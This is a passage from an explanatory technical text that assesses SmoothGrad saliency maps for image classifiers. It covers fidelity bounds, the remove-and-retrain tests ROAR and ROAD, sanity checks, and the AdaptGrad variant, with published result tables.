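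### Fidelity error

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia measure this loss by comparing two maps of the same image from the same network. Their fidelity error is

$$\sup_{S,\,x,\,y}\ \mathbb{E}_A\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_z[M_y(x+z)] - M_y(x)\, \big\rVert .$$

The expression inside the bars is the SmoothGrad map minus the raw gradient. The formula averages the length of this difference over the random choices $A$ in training, then takes the largest value over all training sets $S$, images $x$ and classes $y$.

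They prove that this error is at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the layers' norms. The noise moves an image by about $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, and $\Lambda$ limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. For a chain of ten layers with norm 1, $\Lambda$ is 9, so at $\sigma = 0.2$ the bound for a 224 by 224 colour image is about 700. But no gradient of that network is longer than 1, so two maps can differ by at most 2. The bound is therefore informative only when $\sigma$ is below about 0.0006.

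It also can't hold for ReLU networks. However little noise one adds, a single ReLU unit has inputs just above its threshold where the raw gradient is 1 and the smoothed gradient is about 0.5.

The experiments are better evidence that the error grows. Ye and Farnia measured the average distance between smoothed and unsmoothed maps for their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the distance rose consistently with the noise level on both datasets. But a larger distance doesn't show whether smoothing removed the image part of the map or the network part.

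### Debugging and discovery

Ye and Farnia recommend choosing the noise level to suit the purpose. Debugging a misclassified photograph requires high fidelity, because the goal is to learn what this particular network did, including any quirks from its training. Researchers need stability when they use a network to discover a general phenomenon, such as the signs of anaemia in photographs of the retina, because a pattern that disappears after retraining probably has little to do with anaemia.

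The distinction is useful, but debugging doesn't always require fidelity to the raw gradient. The raw gradient describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the input, and a person debugging a network may care about larger ones. In the ripple example, with the score $x + 0.3\sin(10x)$ and a pixel at $x = 0$, the raw and smoothed maps predict the following changes in the score.

| Increase in pixel value | Actual change in score | Predicted by raw gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.2$ |
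|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 2.00 | 0.70 |

The raw gradient is accurate for the small change but off by a factor of more than nine for the large one. SmoothGrad does better on the large change but poorly on the small one. It differs from the raw gradient by 2.59 at this pixel in both rows.

SmoothGrad explains a smoother function than the network itself. In their 2025 paper on complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues call this function a surrogate. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the surrogate's gradient and the network's, so the raw gradient has a gap of zero. They warn that the surrogate's behaviour is unknown and that networks that behave differently may get the same explanation.

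In the ripple example, smoothing can hide most of a real difference between networks. If two networks learned ripples of opposite sign, their raw gradients at $x = 0$ would be 4 and −2, but their smoothed gradients would be 1.41 and 0.59. Each smoothed gradient still accurately describes how its network behaves on average over a neighbourhood of the image, because the blurred score comes entirely from the original network's outputs. It misleads viewers who take it for the network's response to tiny changes.

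To estimate the gap, the group measured how fine the detail in each map was, using an average of its spatial frequencies, and took the difference between the raw and smoothed maps. The table gives averages over 1,000 images.

| Network and dataset | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design with a smoothed ReLU, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
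| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

On this measure, how much smoothing loses about the single image depends heavily on the network. A network trained with a smoothed ReLU had raw gradients with less fine detail than the ordinary network's SmoothGrad maps, and applying SmoothGrad to it removed little more.

But the measure doesn't depend on where the highlights are. If smoothing moved a highlight from a gazelle's head to its tail without changing the highlight's shape, the gap would be zero. Integrated Gradients has a gap of only 0.007 on the first network, even though it multiplies the gradient by the picture. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the smoothed map kept the features specific to the photograph.

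### Deleting highlighted pixels and retraining

One can also test a map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and seeing what a network can still learn, rather than by comparing the map with the raw gradient. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a ResNet-50 and compute a map for every training and test image.
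2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10 to 90 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their test accuracy.

Lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better map. Without retraining, a network can fail on altered images merely because they look unfamiliar. When 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were deleted at random, the original network classified 0.5 per cent of the images correctly, while retrained networks reached 63.53 per cent. Accuracy on intact images was 76.68 per cent.

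The researchers also ran the opposite test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and deleting the rest. They compared the maps with random rankings and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that uses no network. VarGrad, another method in the table, scores each pixel by the variance of its gradient over the noisy copies. The datasets are Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, and Food-101, which covers 101 kinds of food.

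| Accuracy after retraining (per cent) | Birdsnap, top 90% deleted | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% deleted | Food-101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Sobel filter | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Raw gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
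| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

Accuracy on intact images was 66.65 per cent for Birdsnap and 84.54 per cent for Food-101. Deleting the 90 per cent of each bird photograph that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, while random deletion lowered it by more than 28. By this test, SmoothGrad is worse than the raw gradient, and both are worse than ranking pixels at random. VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad do far better than either.

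The result bears on the class question because the new networks can classify new images only by patterns that recur across images, not by a mark peculiar to one training photograph. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset than a measurement of one network. If SmoothGrad had ranked all the features of the class highest in every image, the new networks would have had little left to learn from. They lost almost no accuracy, which counts against the simple view that SmoothGrad's highlights contain the class features and the rest of the map doesn't.

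Redundancy could explain part of this. If a bird's head and wing each identify the species, deleting only the head doesn't lower accuracy. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data in which four of 16 numbers carried the same information about the class. Deleting the 12 useless numbers first left accuracy unchanged, as it should, but accuracy may also stay the same until the last of the four useful numbers is deleted. Redundancy can't explain why SmoothGrad did worse than random deletion, though, since both rankings were tested on the same photographs.

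The signs of the gradients probably matter more. Deleting the top 90 per cent of pixels leaves the bottom 10 per cent, and for SmoothGrad these worked as well as the top 10 per cent. Both gave much higher accuracy than a random 10 per cent. A signed ranking would produce this pattern, because the strongly negative pixels at the bottom can also lie on the bird. DiffROAR avoids this problem by ranking gradients by their absolute size. Hooker's table has no row for the absolute value of the finished SmoothGrad average, which people usually look at, so the test may underrate the maps they see.

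Squaring a single raw gradient made it only slightly better than random, so ignoring the sign doesn't explain all of squared SmoothGrad's success. Squared SmoothGrad also counts the gradient's variance, and VarGrad, which uses the variance alone, does about as well. The researchers observed that the average was often small by comparison. In this test, the fluctuation that SmoothGrad averages away located useful pixels better than the average did.

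### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a serious flaw in ROAR. As with DiffROAR, deleting an object can leave a gap that reveals the class, so accuracy stays high and a good map gets a bad score.

They express this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the altered image $x'$, the class $C$ and the mask $M$ of deleted pixels,

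$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero when the network can identify exactly which pixels are missing, which is nearly always possible if they all have the same colour.

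To see how much the masks reveal, the group trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from smoothed Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

This is also a comparison across images, because the network had to classify new masks by what masks of the same class had in common. Smoothed maps can evidently share a class pattern. But Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the image, so a horse-shaped mask may reflect only the horse's outline. Training another network on Sobel-filter masks would show how much class information the outline provides by itself.

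To fix this, the group fills each gap with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the group solves a system of equations for all the missing values together. It also adds a little random noise to make the filling harder to detect.

Before the correction, the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four versions when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and the best when the lowest-ranked were removed first. With the new filling, it was the best in both orders, ahead of the unsmoothed, squared and VarGrad versions. Across all eight methods tested, the rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

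Rong and colleagues did not test smoothed raw gradients (SmoothGrad). The correction might help SmoothGrad too, because smoothed Integrated Gradients did almost as badly in Hooker's experiments, leaving 64.54 per cent accuracy on Birdsnap after 90 per cent deletion. Without that test, the ROAR results are only weak evidence that SmoothGrad misses class features.

With the corrected filling, rankings with and without retraining were similar, so the group proposed ROAD, a test that skips retraining and takes less than 1 per cent of the computing time. However, ROAD measures what the original network relies on rather than what a new network could learn from the dataset, so it is less relevant to whether a feature is useful across the class.

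ROAR still has another bias, which Song, Cha and Seo (2023) traced to a preference for blurry masks. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, they showed that processing a map without using the network or the data can often improve its ROAR score, although such processing can't add information about the network. They found the same pattern in ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect, in which blurring one method's maps brought its score level with those of methods that produce smoother maps.

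A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. Rong's group measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours in CIFAR-10. Deleting scattered pixels leaves most of their near-copies in place, whereas deleting a solid patch removes those too. Hooker's group noticed that the squared version and VarGrad tended to delete whole objects, so part of their large advantage may come from the shape of the deleted region.

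### Maps that only trace edges

A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the objects in the photograph, even if it contains nothing about the network. The weight-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, can detect such maps. A Sobel filter fails the test because randomising the network's weights doesn't change the filter's output.

According to Ye and Farnia, SmoothGrad passed these checks, so its maps depend on the weights and not only on the photograph. They may still contain some edges unrelated to training, because a map can pass without changing completely.

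Passing these checks doesn't show whether the part of a map that depends on the weights comes from the class or from the image. In the limit of very large noise, the map shared by all images would pass because it changes with the weights, even though it contains nothing about the single image. Ye and Farnia leave the effect of the noise level on these checks to future work.

One of the checks also randomises the labels of the training images, which is closer to the class question. Any features that the resulting network's maps share with those of a normally trained network can't come from learning the classes. Running this comparison at several noise levels would show whether smoothing increases the share of the map that depends on real labels.

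### Noise outside the pixel range

Adding noise to a black pixel makes it darker than black half the time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that gradients from images with such invalid pixels leave noise in the map that averaging cannot remove. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with $\sigma$ at 20 per cent of the pixel range, 12.62 per cent of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph had some.

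Their alternative, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise level in proportion to the distance between its value and the nearer end of the pixel range. At the recommended setting, with values from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets a $\sigma$ of 0.22, a pixel of value 0.1 gets 0.045, and a black or white pixel gets no noise.

| Sparseness (higher is better) | VGG-16 | InceptionV3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
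| Raw gradient | 0.542 | 0.555 | 0.563 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.554 |
| AdaptGrad | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.566 |

Sparseness measures how clearly a few pixels stand out. The gains are small, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure evaluates explanations only indirectly. A map that highlighted one arbitrary pixel would be extremely sparse. The experiment does not show that out-of-range values caused SmoothGrad's lower scores, because AdaptGrad also changes how much noise each pixel gets within the range. Redrawing any out-of-range value while keeping $\sigma$ fixed would separate the two effects.

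On MNIST, where most pixels are black, AdaptGrad adds little noise, so its maps should stay close to the raw gradient. This fits the scores from a test of whether maps stay the same when all the data is shifted by a constant. The raw gradient scored 0.3483, AdaptGrad 0.3480 and SmoothGrad 0.3625.

AdaptGrad also makes it harder to compare maps of different photographs of a class. SmoothGrad blurs the class score in the same way for every image, but AdaptGrad's blur depends on the brightness of each pixel. The score is therefore blurred differently for a gazelle in shadow than for one in moderate light, so their maps can differ even where the network responds to the same feature in both.
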